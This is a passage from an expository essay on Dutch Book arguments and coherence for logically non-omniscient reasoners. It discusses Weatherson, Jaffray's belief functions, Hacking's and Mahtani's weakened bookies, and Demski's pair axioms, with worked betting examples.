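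Hájek doubts that being open to a semi-Dutch Book reveals any inconsistency in the agent's evaluations. He also points out that strict coherence conflicts with conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence. An agent who learns E by this rule becomes certain of it, even though E is not a logical truth. John Earman considered this a serious internal problem for the Bayesian view. The conflict is less serious when coherence is relative to the allowed worlds. Once a search rules out every world in which E is false, certainty about E no longer exposes the agent to any loss in an allowed world.

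### One price, or separate buying and selling prices

So far the agent has bought and sold at the same price. An agent who is very unsure about D7 might prefer to pay at most 0.05 for the bet and sell it for no less than 0.2. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni motivate such gaps with an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions (*A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, 2023). The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. An agent with a single price has to pick one number from that range, whereas a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 2/3 express exactly what the agent knows. The statistician Peter Walley called the insistence on single numbers the "Bayesian dogma of precision".

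L(A) is the agent's highest buying price for a bet on A. We don't need a separate symbol for selling prices, because selling a bet on A for u has the same payoff as buying a bet on ¬A for 1 − u.

Now suppose the agent's buying prices are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for ¬A. These prices are safe if the agent only buys, because the two bets together cost it 0.9 and pay 1. If the agent must also sell at these prices, the bookie can buy both bets for 0.9 and collect 1, a guaranteed gain of 0.1.

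The inverse argument also becomes easier, because it requires only a probability P in the hull with P(A) ≥ L(A) for every sentence A on the list, rather than one that equals every price. Every purchase is then fair or favourable under P, so no package of such bets can lose in every world.

An agent whose buying price is 0 for every sentence can never lose, but its prices express no opinion about anything. Corsi and colleagues explain that Walley therefore also required that no combination of the agent's other bets justify raising a price. For example, suppose A and B are exclusive, and the agent's buying prices are L(A) = L(B) = 0.3 and L(A ∨ B) = 0.5. No package of purchases at these prices is a Dutch Book. But the agent would pay 0.6 for the bets on A and B together, which pay the same as a bet on A ∨ B, so its price of 0.5 for that bet is too low.

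A list of prices meets both requirements exactly when it extends to a *lower probability*, which assigns each sentence its smallest value across some set of probabilities. For mutually exclusive sentences, a lower probability satisfies L(A) + L(B) ≤ L(A ∨ B), but the two sides need not be equal. Demski's third axiom requires them to be equal, so it suits only agents who buy and sell at the same price.

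### Bets that pay only on proof

The classical theorems assume that every bet eventually gets settled. Anyone with enough time can settle a bet on a digit of π by computing the digit, but mathematicians may never prove or refute an open conjecture. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, argues that a bet wins only once people know the outcome, and that this changes which prices are coherent.

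Weatherson's example is a pair of bets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. One pays $1 if he did and the other pays $1 if he didn't, with interest from the day of the bet to make up for any delay. Weatherson thinks it may be reasonable to quote less than 50 cents for each, since quite possibly nobody will ever find out and neither bet will pay. If an agent quotes 45 cents for each, a bookie who buys both pays 90 cents. The bookie collects $1 if the truth emerges but loses the 90 cents if it never does, so this package is not a Dutch Book. Weatherson, following a point of Gilbert Harman's, says that insisting it is one assumes that one of the bets must pay, which is the point in dispute.

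Weatherson concludes that probability should rest on intuitionistic logic. In this logic, proving "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, so "A or ¬A" is not a general law. His rule for bets matches. A bet on A ∨ B wins only if the bet on A wins or the bet on B wins. The prices must then satisfy four conditions, in which "implies" and "logical truth" have their intuitionistic meaning:

1. Logical falsehoods have price 0.
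2. Logical truths have price 1.
3. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A ∨ B) + P(A ∧ B) for all A and B.

In classical logic, the fourth condition follows from additivity for exclusive sentences. The derivation splits B into B ∧ A and B ∧ ¬A, which relies on A ∨ ¬A. Weatherson shows that without A ∨ ¬A, the exclusive version is too weak. Suppose p and q are unrelated sentences, and the agent posts a price of 1 on everything that follows from p ∨ q and 0 on everything else. These prices are additive for every exclusive pair. But the bookie can sell the agent a bet on p ∨ q for 1 and buy bets on p and q for nothing. The bet on p ∨ q pays only if p or q pays, so the agent must pay out at least as much as it collects, and it loses at least 1.

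Weatherson also proves the inverse theorem by a different method from the proof by expectation. Weatherson treats a package as two lists of unit bets, one the agent buys and one it sells, and repeats a bet to represent a larger stake. For the package to be a Dutch Book, the list the agent buys would have to cost more than the list it sells but never pay out more.

For any list of k sentences, let c₁ be the sentence "at least one of them is true", c₂ "at least two of them are true", and so on up to c_k. Weatherson proves by induction that the k sentences have the same total price as c₁ to c_k. For k = 2 this is the fourth condition, since c₁ is A ∨ B and c₂ is A ∧ B. Suppose the list that the agent sells always pays at least as much as the list it buys. Then for every n, "the bought list pays at least n" implies "the sold list pays at least n", so by the third condition the first sentence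 costs no more than the second. Summing over all n shows that the bought list costs no more than the sold list, so the package can't be a Dutch Book.

This is a complete inverse argument for bets that may never pay, but it assumes everyone involved is logically proficient. An agent who hasn't noticed that A implies B may violate the third condition.

### Why a condition on pairs is not enough

Demski adopts the idea of unsettled bets but keeps classical proofs, which changes when bets on disjunctions pay. A classical proof can establish that one of D0 to D9 is true without revealing which. The bet on the disjunction of all ten therefore pays immediately under Demski's rule, whereas under Weatherson's it doesn't pay until someone finds the digit.

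His version of the additivity argument works in only one direction. Suppose the agent's prices are 0.3 on each of two exclusive sentences A and B, and 0.5 on A ∨ B. In the earlier package, the agent buys the bets on A and B for 0.6 and sells the bet on A ∨ B for 0.5, so it starts 0.1 down. If somebody proves A or B, the agent collects 1 but also owes 1, since the same proof establishes A ∨ B. If somebody proves only A ∨ B, the agent owes 1 and collects nothing. It loses at least 0.1 in every case.

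Now change the price of A ∨ B to 0.7. The bookie reverses the package, and the agent is again 0.1 down at the start. But if somebody proves A ∨ B and nobody ever proves A or B, the agent collects 1 and pays nothing, so it finishes 0.9 ahead. A sure loss is no longer available. The argument therefore supports only

P(A) + P(B) ≤ P(A ∨ B) for exclusive A and B.

Demski calls this "sub-additivity". The usual name is *superadditivity*, because the whole is worth at least the sum of its parts, though terminology in this area varies.

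Superadditivity for exclusive pairs does not support an inverse argument. Let a, b and c be three exclusive and exhaustive cases, and suppose the agent posts these prices:

- 0 on each of a, b and c
- 0.6 on each of a ∨ b, b ∨ c and a ∨ c
- 1 on a ∨ b ∨ c

Every exclusive pair satisfies the condition. For the pair a and b, it is 0 + 0 ≤ 0.6, and for the pair a and (b ∨ c), it is 0 + 0.6 ≤ 1. But the bookie can sell the agent bets on all three two-case disjunctions for a total of 1.8 and buy bets on the three single cases for nothing.

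| Strongest result that anyone proves | Agent collects | Agent pays out | Agent's total, after paying 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case, such as a | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| A disjunction of two cases, such as a ∨ b | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Only a ∨ b ∨ c | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |

The agent loses at least 0.8 whatever happens. The problem comes from how the three disjunctions relate to each other, so a condition that compares two exclusive sentences at a time cannot rule it out.

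### Belief functions

In 1989, Jean-Yves Jaffray found the condition that does suffice. *Coherence in the aggregate (2016)* describes his setting as one of "partially resolved uncertainty". People eventually learn some non-contradictory sentence e and nothing stronger. A bet on A pays 1 if e implies A, and 0 otherwise. With three cases, e can be any of the seven sentences that appear in the prices above.

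Each possible e gives a row of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each bet. The geometric theorem applies to these rows just as it does to worlds. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) covers modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics, and *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* (2016) summarises and slightly extends the results that followed.

Applied to Jaffray's rows, the theorem makes prices safe exactly when there are weights m(e), at least 0 and summing to 1, such that

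P(A) = the sum of m(e) over every e that implies A.

A function of this form is a *belief function*, the central object in Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. Here we can interpret m(e) as the chance that e will be the strongest result anyone proves. Jaffray proved that a list of prices allows no Dutch Book under his payment rule if and only if it extends to a belief function. Williams (2013) reports in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that Paris used the same mathematics for theories of vagueness in which "red or not red" can be true of a borderline patch even though neither "red" nor "not red" is.

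We can also recognise belief functions without looking for weights. They assign 0 to contradictions and 1 to tautologies, and they satisfy a series of inequalities, starting with

P(A ∨ B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∧ B)

for two sentences. For three, it is

P(A ∨ B ∨ C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A ∧ B) − P(A ∧ C) − P(B ∧ C) + P(A ∧ B ∧ C).

For n sentences, the right side adds the prices of the single sentences, subtracts those of all conjunctions of two, adds those of all conjunctions of three, and so on. In ordinary probability, each line holds as an equation. This is the inclusion–exclusion formula, which corrects for counting overlaps more than once.

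The two sides can differ because e may imply a disjunction without implying any of its disjuncts. Any given e implies a conjunction exactly when it implies every conjunct, so the alternating sum on the right is 1 if e implies at least one of the n sentences and 0 if it implies none. In the first case, the disjunction on the left also pays 1. In the second, it can pay either 0 or 1. The left side is therefore at least as large as the right for every e, and taking a weighted average preserves this inequality.

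The inequalities are also sufficient if they hold for every n, because together they ensure the weights are not negative. In the example with three cases, the zero prices on a, b and c force their weights to be 0. Each disjunction of two cases must then have a weight of 0.6, which leaves 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for the disjunction of all three. So no nonnegative weights fit these prices, and the shortfall of 0.8 equals the agent's smallest loss in the table.

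The inequality for two sentences already rules out these prices. With A = a ∨ b and B = b ∨ c, it requires 1 ≥ 0.6 + 0.6 − 0, which is false. If the agent lowers the price of each two-case disjunction to 0.4, every inequality for two sentences holds, but the inequality for three fails because it requires 1 ≥ 1.2. The same package as before then costs the agent 1.2 and returns at most 1. In general, prices that satisfy the inequalities for small n can still violate those for larger n.

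Whether an agent can be exploited also depends on which sentences it prices. Corsi and colleagues show that an agent is safe under Jaffray's rule if it prices only the three disjunctions, all at the same value above 1/3 and up to 1/2. For example, weights of 0.2 on each single case and 0.4 on the disjunction of all three reproduce prices of 0.4. The agent becomes exploitable only when it also prices the single cases at 0.

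Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, notes that belief functions are a special kind of coherent lower probability. Not every coherent lower probability is a belief function, as the prices of 0, 0.4 and 1 show. Each price is the lowest probability its sentence receives when the cases a, b and c have probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0, 0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0, 0.4). So the prices are acceptable as buying prices for bets that somebody will settle, but not as single prices for bets that pay only on proof.

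Suppose an agent prices each single case at 0, each disjunction of two cases at q, and the disjunction of all three at 1. Which values of q pass depends entirely on which bets the bookie may use.

| Permitted bets | Values of q with no Dutch Book |
|---|---|
| Single bets, all settled | 0 to 1 |
| Finite packages at one price, all settled | none |
| Finite packages of purchases only, all settled | 0 to 2/3 (0 to 1/2 if Walley's second requirement also applies) |
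| Finite packages at one price, paying only on proof | 0 to 1/3 |

In the second row, the bookie buys the bets on a, b and c for nothing and is certain to collect 1. In the third row, the limit is 2/3 because exactly two of the three disjunctions are true, so the agent pays 3q and gets back 2.

Jaffray's rule pays out on everything that e implies, whether or not anyone has noticed the implication, which is awkward for a reasoner with limited time. Bets could instead pay only on sentences that an actual search has derived, but the search might derive A and B without deriving A ∧ B. The geometric theorem still applies to the new rows of payoffs, but the inequalities may fail, because they rely on a conjunction paying whenever both its parts do.

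### Stakes paid in advance and bets called off

Weatherson, Demski and Jaffray have the buyer pay at the start and get no refund if the bet never pays out. The alternative is to call off the bet and refund the price if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence.

A price paid in advance combines an opinion about whether a conjecture is true with an opinion about whether anyone will prove it, whereas a price with refunds reflects only an opinion about which way the question will go if someone resolves it. Suppose a conjecture has a 0.3 chance of being proved, a 0.1 chance of being refuted, and a 0.6 chance of remaining open. If buyers pay in advance, the fair price is 0.3 for a bet on the conjecture and 0.1 for a bet on its negation. With refunds, only the cases that someone settles matter, so the fair prices are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which again sum to 1.

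Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, makes a similar point in reply to Weatherson, using the same theory of vagueness that Paris's result covers. If bets on vague sentences are called off, the coherent prices are probabilities of truth given that the sentence has a truth value. If those bets pay a fraction of the stake, the prices are expected degrees of truth, and if they pay nothing, the prices are probabilities of truth. Dietz prefers the last arrangement because, in that logic, it is the only one that ensures a bet on a sentence never costs more than a bet on something the sentence entails. This reason doesn't carry over to classical proofs. If A implies B, any refutation of B also refutes A, so a bet on A still costs no more than a bet on B when undecided bets are called off.

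Refunds cause a different problem for an inverse argument, because a package isn't a Dutch Book at any prices if all its bets might remain open forever. In that outcome, the agent gets all its money back. An agent who prices A at 0.6 and ¬A at 0.5 would therefore count as safe. To rule out such an agent, we must either count semi-Dutch Books or consider only outcomes that settle at least one of the bets.

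Refunds do not restore additivity either. In the example with three exclusive cases, suppose that a, b and c each have a 0.2 chance of being proved, and that there is a 0.4 chance that nobody will prove anything stronger than a ∨ b. With refunds, a and b each have a fair price of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, while a ∨ b has a fair price of 0.8. Demski's third axiom requires the price of a ∨ b to equal the sum of the prices of a and b, so he needs somebody to settle every bet eventually. Bets on digits of π meet that condition. A bet on a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute does not, if only a proof in Peano arithmetic can settle it.

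## Choosing what the bookie knows

Each fact the bookie learns rules out worlds, which can only shrink the convex hull, so safe prices may become exploitable even if the agent changes nothing.

### A bookie with one extra fact

Suppose the agent prices D7 at 0.1 and the bookie has computed the digit. If the digit is 7, the bookie buys the bet for 0.1 and collects 1. If it is anything else, the bookie sells the bet to the agent and keeps the 0.1. This works for any sentence that the bookie has settled and the agent has priced strictly between 0 and 1.

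The bookie can profit just as much from knowing how two sentences are related. Suppose the agent prices A, ¬A and B at 0.5 each and, seeing no connection between A and B, prices A ∧ B at 0.25. The bookie knows that A implies B, and buys bets on ¬A and A ∧ B for a total of 0.75. The bet on ¬A pays 1 if A is false, and the bet on A ∧ B pays 1 if A is true, since B is then true as well, so the bookie makes 0.25 in either case.

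An agent that misses an implication can still avoid a loss by luck. If it had priced A ∧ B at 0.5, this package would have gained the bookie nothing. But an agent can't count on being lucky about every implication it misses. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that, on de Finetti's formulation, a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe.

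A sure loss doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the agent if the bookie knows more than the agent does. The philosopher Ian Hacking compared such a loss to losing a bet on a double-headed coin. Someone who takes the coin for an ordinary one sensibly prices heads at 0.5, and an opponent who knows that it has two heads buys the bet and cannot lose. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015), adds a case in which the bookie uses extra knowledge to choose when to bet. Betty knows that a fair coin has been tossed but hasn't seen the result. A bookie who offers her a bet on heads only if the coin has landed tails will win every time, even though Betty is not incoherent.

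The classical argument treats logical knowledge differently from factual knowledge. Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that its bookie needs no more factual knowledge than the agent, only enough logic and mathematics to spot a violation of the axioms. Hacking wanted to treat the two kinds of knowledge the same way. The package with ¬A and A ∧ B supports him, since the agent makes the same bets and loses the same amount if the bookie has instead learned by observation that A is never true without B.

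People also don't always learn mathematics by proof. Eells gives the example of finding the blackjack strategy with the highest expected return against a casino that plays by fixed rules. The mathematics was intractable, so people ran computer simulations and looked at the results. It would be odd to call a player irrational for not having run the simulation, when we would call someone who hasn't looked at the back of a coin merely uninformed.

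Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion by asking which worlds should count when we call a choice irrational because another is better in all of them. If only the actual world counted, every unlucky choice would be irrational. Counting all metaphysically possible worlds is still too strict, because a choice could then be irrational just because the person didn't know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man. In both cases, only someone better informed could tell that the other option is better. The same is true if we count only the logically possible worlds, since a person may not have reasoned long enough to rule out the impossible ones.

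Pettigrew notes that the ordinary argument for the full probability axioms works only if W contains no logically impossible worlds, whereas the converse theorem requires W to contain at least all the logically possible ones. Adding impossible worlds makes some agents who violate the full axioms safe from Dutch books, and the task is to find weaker axioms that describe the agents who are then safe.

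### Hacking's weaker axioms

Hacking proposed such axioms in his 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He used sentences instead of propositions as the objects of belief, because philosophers usually treat logically equivalent propositions as the same proposition. On that view, nobody could believe that N is divisible by 2 and by 3 while doubting that it is divisible by 6. With sentences, an agent who hasn't noticed the equivalence can post different prices for the two.

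A sentence is *personally possible* for an agent if the agent does not know that it is false. Hacking used "know" in what he called the examiner's sense, in which people need not know everything that follows from what they know. In a passage that Eells quotes, Hacking says that a man can know p, know that p implies q, and know that the inference from these to q is valid, yet not know q "simply because he has not thought of putting them together".

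Dropping this one inference makes a large difference. In some complete systems of first-order logic, every proof starts from axioms and uses only the rule "from p and 'p implies q', infer q". If knowledge were closed under that rule, anyone who knew the axioms would know every first-order logical truth, however long its shortest proof.

In Eells's restatement, Hacking keeps the requirement that prices not be negative and changes the other two axioms:

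1. If the agent knows that A is true, P(A) = 1.
2. If the agent knows that A ∧ B is false, P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

Hacking's axioms closely resemble Demski's pair axioms, and both concern only single sentences and pairs. Hacking requires the agent to know that ¬A or A ∧ B is false, while Demski requires an entry in S that records a contradiction in {¬A} or {A, B}. Hacking's axioms also cover facts the agent has learned by observation.

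Hacking defended the axioms with a modified Dutch Book theorem. Its inverse half is:

**If an agent's prices satisfy these axioms, a bookie who knows no more than the agent cannot bet in such a way that the bookie knows he will win.**

The theorem rules out a bookie who, without knowing more than the agent, knows in advance that a package of bets will lose the agent money in every logically possible world. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a loss, or even that it could, because a bookie might find such a package by chance.

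Eells describes a revised Dutch Book argument that Hacking "suggests" for the weaker axioms, but mentions no separate proof of the inverse half. The classical proof doesn't supply one, because it relies on logical relations that the agent may not have noticed. An obvious case to check for a failure is one where the agent knows only that three particular sentences cannot all be true, because neither axiom applies directly.

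The words "knows no more" are also ambiguous. Suppose the agent knows A and knows that A implies B, but has never inferred B and prices it at 0.4. Hacking's axioms fix the prices of the two known sentences at 1 but can allow the price of 0.4 for B. A bookie who starts from the same two facts and does infer B will buy the bet on B for 0.4, knowing that it pays 1. In the examiner's sense, this bookie knows B and the agent doesn't, so the theorem excludes him.

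But the ordinary half of the theorem fails if the bookie never combines facts. Suppose an agent knows that A and B are incompatible and prices A, B and A ∨ B at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. To know that the standard package of bets wins, the bookie must combine the incompatibility with the three prices and do some arithmetic. If he hasn't thought to do this, he doesn't know that he will win, even though the agent has violated an axiom. A usable theorem must therefore specify both the facts the bookie may start from and the inferences he may make.

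### Between personal and logical possibility

Hacking described a hierarchy running from personal possibility to logical possibility. If the agent's factual knowledge is held fixed, moving towards logical possibility excludes more sentences and so demands more of the agent. At the personal end, a contradiction remains possible until the agent recognises it. A stricter standard would exclude any sentence that a truth table can refute, and a still stricter one any sentence that first-order logic can refute. These standards correspond to narrower and wider readings of "tautology" in the classical axioms.

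Hacking also cited an earlier weakening of coherence by John Vickers, whose *Some Remarks on Coherence and Subjective Probability* (1965) treats probability as a logic of partial belief. Vickers's later *Logic, Probability, and Coherence* (2001) makes both coherence and probability relative to a chosen concept of necessity, T. A T-probability gives 1 to every T-necessary sentence and is additive over disjunctions of pairwise T-incompatible sentences.

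The matching test of coherence uses de Finetti's theorem that the expected number of truths in a finite set of sentences equals the sum of their probabilities. If T has enough arithmetic to prove that exactly one of D0 to D9 is true, the expected number of truths is 1, so the ten prices must sum to 1. In other sets, the number of truths may vary. Prices fail the test if their sum over some finite set is above the maximum or below the minimum number of truths consistent with T. Vickers proves that the functions that pass are exactly the T-probabilities.

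This equivalence includes an inverse result, and the axioms used for it cover incompatibility only between pairs. But a concept of necessity determines which sets of any size are consistent and what follows from them. Personal knowledge in Hacking's sense need not determine either, so Vickers's result does not settle whether Hacking's axioms are enough.

### Eells's objection

Eells agrees that the classical axioms are too strong, but considers Hacking's "much too weak". If an agent is unaware that its prices are incoherent, a bookie who knows no more than the agent must be unaware of it too. So Hacking's theory seems to require only that the agent not *know* that it is incoherent. The agent in effect sets its own standard for how obvious a logical fact must be before overlooking it counts as irrational.

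This describes Hacking's bookie fairly but is a little harsh on the axioms. The agent with prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 on A, B and A ∨ B violates additivity as soon as it knows that A and B are incompatible, whether or not it has checked its prices. The worry that an agent can set its own standard is harder to answer, and it also applies to Demski's model. An agent that never runs a search has an empty record S, so the pair axioms require only that its prices lie between 0 and 1.

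Eells would draw the line by complexity, excusing an agent for missing complicated logical facts but not simple ones. Part of the argument is an objection to Daniel Garber's rival proposal, which requires omniscience about truth-functional logic and ignores all other logical structure. Garber's agents must be certain of tautologies too long for anyone to check, yet they may doubt "for all x, if Fx then Fx", which anyone can see is true. Requiring omniscience about first-order logic instead would only produce new examples of both problems. Eells also considers letting rationality come in degrees, according to where the line falls for a particular agent, but doesn't develop a measure of complexity for either version.

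In Demski's model, such a line would be a rule about searching, which might require every agent to have searched all sufficiently short sets of sentences for a certain time. Pettigrew, who has developed Hacking's proposal in detail, also separates the two issues. He judges prices by the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out, and uses a theorem about the value of information to say when it is irrational not to have ruled out more. An inverse argument can then take S as given, but it cannot show that an agent has thought enough. Garrabrant and colleagues put the computational limit on the bookie instead, by considering only betting strategies that a program can construct in polynomial time.

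### A bookie who doesn't know what the words mean

Mahtani restricts the bookie in almost the opposite way. Her bookie may know any fact about the world and has a list of the agent's prices. He understands the structure of the sentences and logical words such as "all" and "not", but doesn't know what the non-logical words mean. For all he knows, "All whales are mammals" might mean that all fish are pencils. An agent is incoherent only if some package of bets loses money under *every* interpretation of the sentences.

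The definition follows a standard account of logical consistency, in which a set of sentences is consistent if some interpretation makes them all true. Prices of 0.6 on "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 on its negation fail, because exactly one of the sentences is true whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. The price of 0.5 on the double-headed coin passes, because "the coin lands heads" is false under some interpretations.

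Mahtani's restriction doesn't protect an agent who hasn't noticed a logical relation, because a package of bets can lose under every interpretation even if nobody can tell that it does. Suppose the digit of π is 7, and let F be the conjunction of the finitely many axioms of arithmetic used in some proof of D7. An agent who prices D7 at 0.1 and prices nothing else is safe, since D7 is false under some interpretations of its symbols. But if the agent also prices F at 1, a bookie can sell it a bet on F and buy a bet on D7 from it, leaving it 0.9 down at the start. D7 is true under every interpretation that makes F true, so the agent never wins more on F than it owes on D7, and it loses at least 0.9 under every interpretation.

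| Prices | At fault for Hacking? | At fault for Mahtani? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on heads, for a coin with two heads | Only if the agent knows about the coin | No |
| 0.1 on D7 (which is true) and 1 on F | Only if the agent knows D7 | Yes |
| 0.9 on a very long tautology | Only if the agent knows that it is true | Yes |
| 0.9 on "nothing is red and green all over" | Only if the agent knows that it is true | No |

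The last row leads to one of the objections in the published reply, Pust's *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2021). Rationality seems to require certainty about some sentences that are not truths of standard logic, including the one about red and green. Suppose an agent prices a bet on "x is taller than y and y is taller than z" at 0.4 but a bet on "x is taller than z" at 0.2. A bookie who sells the agent the first bet and buys the second makes at least 0.2, but he has to know what "taller" means to see that this profit is guaranteed.

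Pust proposes that a Dutch Book should reveal a failure that someone could detect without empirical information about the world outside the agent's beliefs. This handles the "taller" case and excuses people who don't know that water is H₂O. But it seems to help little with logical uncertainty, because anyone with enough time can work out a digit of π without observing the world.

Pust's other objection concerns the case that motivated Mahtani. Charlotte prices "London is a capital city" at 0.75, but she isn't certain what her own degree of belief is, and prices "my degree of belief that London is a capital city is 0.75" at 0.8. A bookie who can see her prices buys the second bet for 0.8 and collects 1. Mahtani thinks Charlotte has done nothing incoherent. Mahtani's account keeps this bet from counting as a Dutch book by reinterpreting "degree of belief" as half the usual quantity, which makes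 the second sentence false.

Pust replies that this reinterpretation may not be available. Some logics treat "my", "now" and "degree of belief" as logical terms, and there is no agreed principle for excluding them. In such a logic, the bookie sees that Charlotte's degree of belief in some sentence L is 0.75, and he sees another sentence that gives her present degree of belief in L as 0.75. He knows that the second sentence is true without knowing what L means. An inverse argument therefore needs care with bets on the agent's own prices. The bookie can read those prices, so even an agent who obeys the probability axioms isn't safe on such bets unless it is also certain what its prices are.

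In a later paper, *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani argues that the interpretation of these theorems can vary along several dimensions. For Demski's question, it is best to state what the bookie knows as part of the theorem.

### Three bookies

Demski's description of the bookie as "equally logically ignorant" doesn't specify how much the bookie may work out from the record S. Three answers are worth testing, and each defines a different bookie. All three bookies know the agent's prices and can do arithmetic. They also infer from a contradiction in {¬A} that A is true, and from a contradiction in {A, B} that A and B are not both true.

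- **The single-constraint bookie** picks one constraint from S and must be able to show from that constraint alone that the package wins. He may try every constraint in turn but never uses two together.
- **The full-record bookie** may combine all the constraints in S and draw any conclusion that follows from them. He runs no new searches.
- **The omniscient bookie** knows all of logic, including every contradiction that the agent's search has yet to find.

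Suppose S records that {¬A} and {A, B} are each contradictory, and the agent prices only B, at 0.4. The full-record bookie can infer that A is true and B is false, so he sells the agent a bet on B and keeps the 0.4. The single-constraint bookie can't do this, because B's falsity doesn't follow from either entry alone. If the agent had also priced A and A ∨ B, the pair axioms would have ruled out this price for B, since they require P(A) = 1 and 1 + P(B) = P(A ∨ B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(B) = 0.

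The single-constraint bookie comes closest to what Hacking's examiner means by knowledge, but being safe from him doesn't achieve much if anyone who reads two lines of the agent's own notes can take its money. The omniscient bookie brings back the original problem, since he beats anyone who posts a probability of 0.1 on an uncomputed digit. The full-record bookie seems the fairest opponent for a reasoner with limited time, although combining a long list of constraints may take a lot of computation.

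Each constraint rules out the worlds (truth assignments) in which every sentence in its set is true. Let W₁ be the set of worlds that one chosen constraint leaves, W_S the set that all the constraints in S leave together, and W_L the set of logically possible worlds. If every contradiction in S is genuine, W_L is contained in W_S, and W_S is contained in W₁ whichever constraint the bookie chose, so their convex hulls are nested in the same order. An agent who is safe from the omniscient bookie is therefore safe from the full-record bookie, and one who is safe from the full-record bookie is safe from the single-constraint bookie. Neither implication holds in reverse.

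## Testing the pair axioms

Demski's post leaves open when prices that satisfy the pair axioms exist and whether those axioms are enough for an inverse Dutch Book argument. The derivations below don't come from any of the works discussed so far, but a reader can check them with little more than the hull theorem and arithmetic.

Suitable prices exist whenever the theory behind the search is consistent. They protect the agent from a bookie who bets only on one incompatible pair and its disjunction, but not from the single-constraint bookie or the full-record bookie, unless S also contains many elementary facts about "and", "or" and "not".

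### When suitable prices exist

Suppose the search looks for contradictions between a set of sentences and a background theory such as Peano arithmetic, and reports only genuine ones. If the theory is consistent, it has a model, which is a structure that makes all the theory's axioms true and makes every other sentence of the language either true or false. Pick any model, and let P(A) be 1 if A is true in it and 0 if A is false. These prices satisfy all three axioms:

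1. Every price is 0 or 1, so it lies within the bounds.
2. If S records a contradiction in {¬A}, then ¬A is false in every model of the theory. So A is true in the chosen model, and P(A) = 1.
3. If S records a contradiction in {A, B}, no model makes both sentences true. In the chosen model, A ∨ B is true if one of them is true and false if neither is, so P(A) + P(B) = P(A ∨ B).

Entries of the form con(Γ, n) = 0 impose no constraints. Demski was therefore right to expect that a real proof system would always allow suitable prices, provided its theory is consistent.

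A reasoner with limited time can't use these prices. The digits of π are correct in every model of Peano arithmetic, so the prices are those of an omniscient agent, and no program can compute them. But the axioms only require an agent to respect S, which is finite. The agent can call a sentence *basic* if it isn't built from other sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and then ignore what the basic sentences mean. In place of a model, it can use any row of the truth table for the basic sentences in which every recorded contradictory set has at least one false sentence. The model supplies one such row, so a program that tries every row will find one.

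Weighted averages of these rows also satisfy the axioms, because each axiom is either a linear equation or a bound. Suppose S records that any two of the ten digit sentences D0 to D9 contradict each other. Ten rows each make exactly one of these sentences true, and their equal average gives each digit a price of 0.1, which is the price Savage's bettor wanted to post.

If a row survives, suitable prices exist, but they can also exist when no row survives. For example, S might record contradictions in {¬A}, {¬B}, {¬C} and {A, B, C}. No row survives all four entries, so no consistent theory could produce this record. Yet prices of 1 on A, B and C satisfy the pair axioms, because those axioms don't use the fourth entry. A program can always determine whether suitable prices exist for a given S by checking whether a finite list of linear equations with bounds has a solution.

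### Bets on a single incompatible pair

Suppose S records a contradiction in {A, B}. The bookie bets only on A, B and A ∨ B, at prices a, b and c, and uses only this entry and the meaning of "or". This leaves him with three possible worlds.

| World | A | B | A ∨ B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | a |
| Only B is true | 0 | 1 | 1 | b |
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − c |

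If the three worlds have weights q₁, q₂ and q₃, the weighted averages in the A, B and A ∨ B columns are q₁, q₂ and q₁ + q₂. So the prices lie in the convex hull exactly when a and b are at least 0, c = a + b, and c is at most 1. The last column of the table gives the weights. The pair axioms require exactly these conditions, since the third axiom gives the equation and the first gives the bounds. By the hull theorem, the agent is safe from every package of bets on these three sentences if and only if its prices satisfy the axioms.

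Take prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and let the bookie choose any stakes r, s and t. The agent's payoffs are

- 0.7r − 0.3s + 0.4t if A is true
- −0.3r + 0.7s + 0.4t if B is true
- −0.3r − 0.3s − 0.6t if neither is true.

If we multiply the three payoffs by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and add them up, every stake cancels, so the payoffs can't all be negative. This is a genuine inverse argument, though for a very limited bookie.

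An entry {¬A} works the same way if the bookie bets only on A. Every remaining world makes A true, so the only safe price is 1, as the second axiom requires. If S is empty and the bookie sees no connection between the sentences, any prices between 0 and 1 are safe.

The limit on which sentences the bookie may bet on is essential. If he may also bet on ¬A, and knows what "not" means, he can take 0.1 from an agent who prices A at 0.6 and ¬A at 0.5, even if S is empty. Holding that loss against the axioms would be a little unfair, because they are meant to cover only what the search has found. In the cases that follow, the bookie is therefore not assumed to know what "not" and "or" mean. He knows which sets S records as contradictory, and that the sentences in such a set are not all true.

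### Losses that the axioms permit

Suppose the only entry in S is a contradiction in {¬A}. The second axiom sets P(A) at 1, but no axiom covers the price of ¬A. The agent posts a price of 0.3 for ¬A, and the bookie sells the agent a unit bet on it. S records ¬A as false, so the bet pays nothing and the bookie keeps the 0.3.

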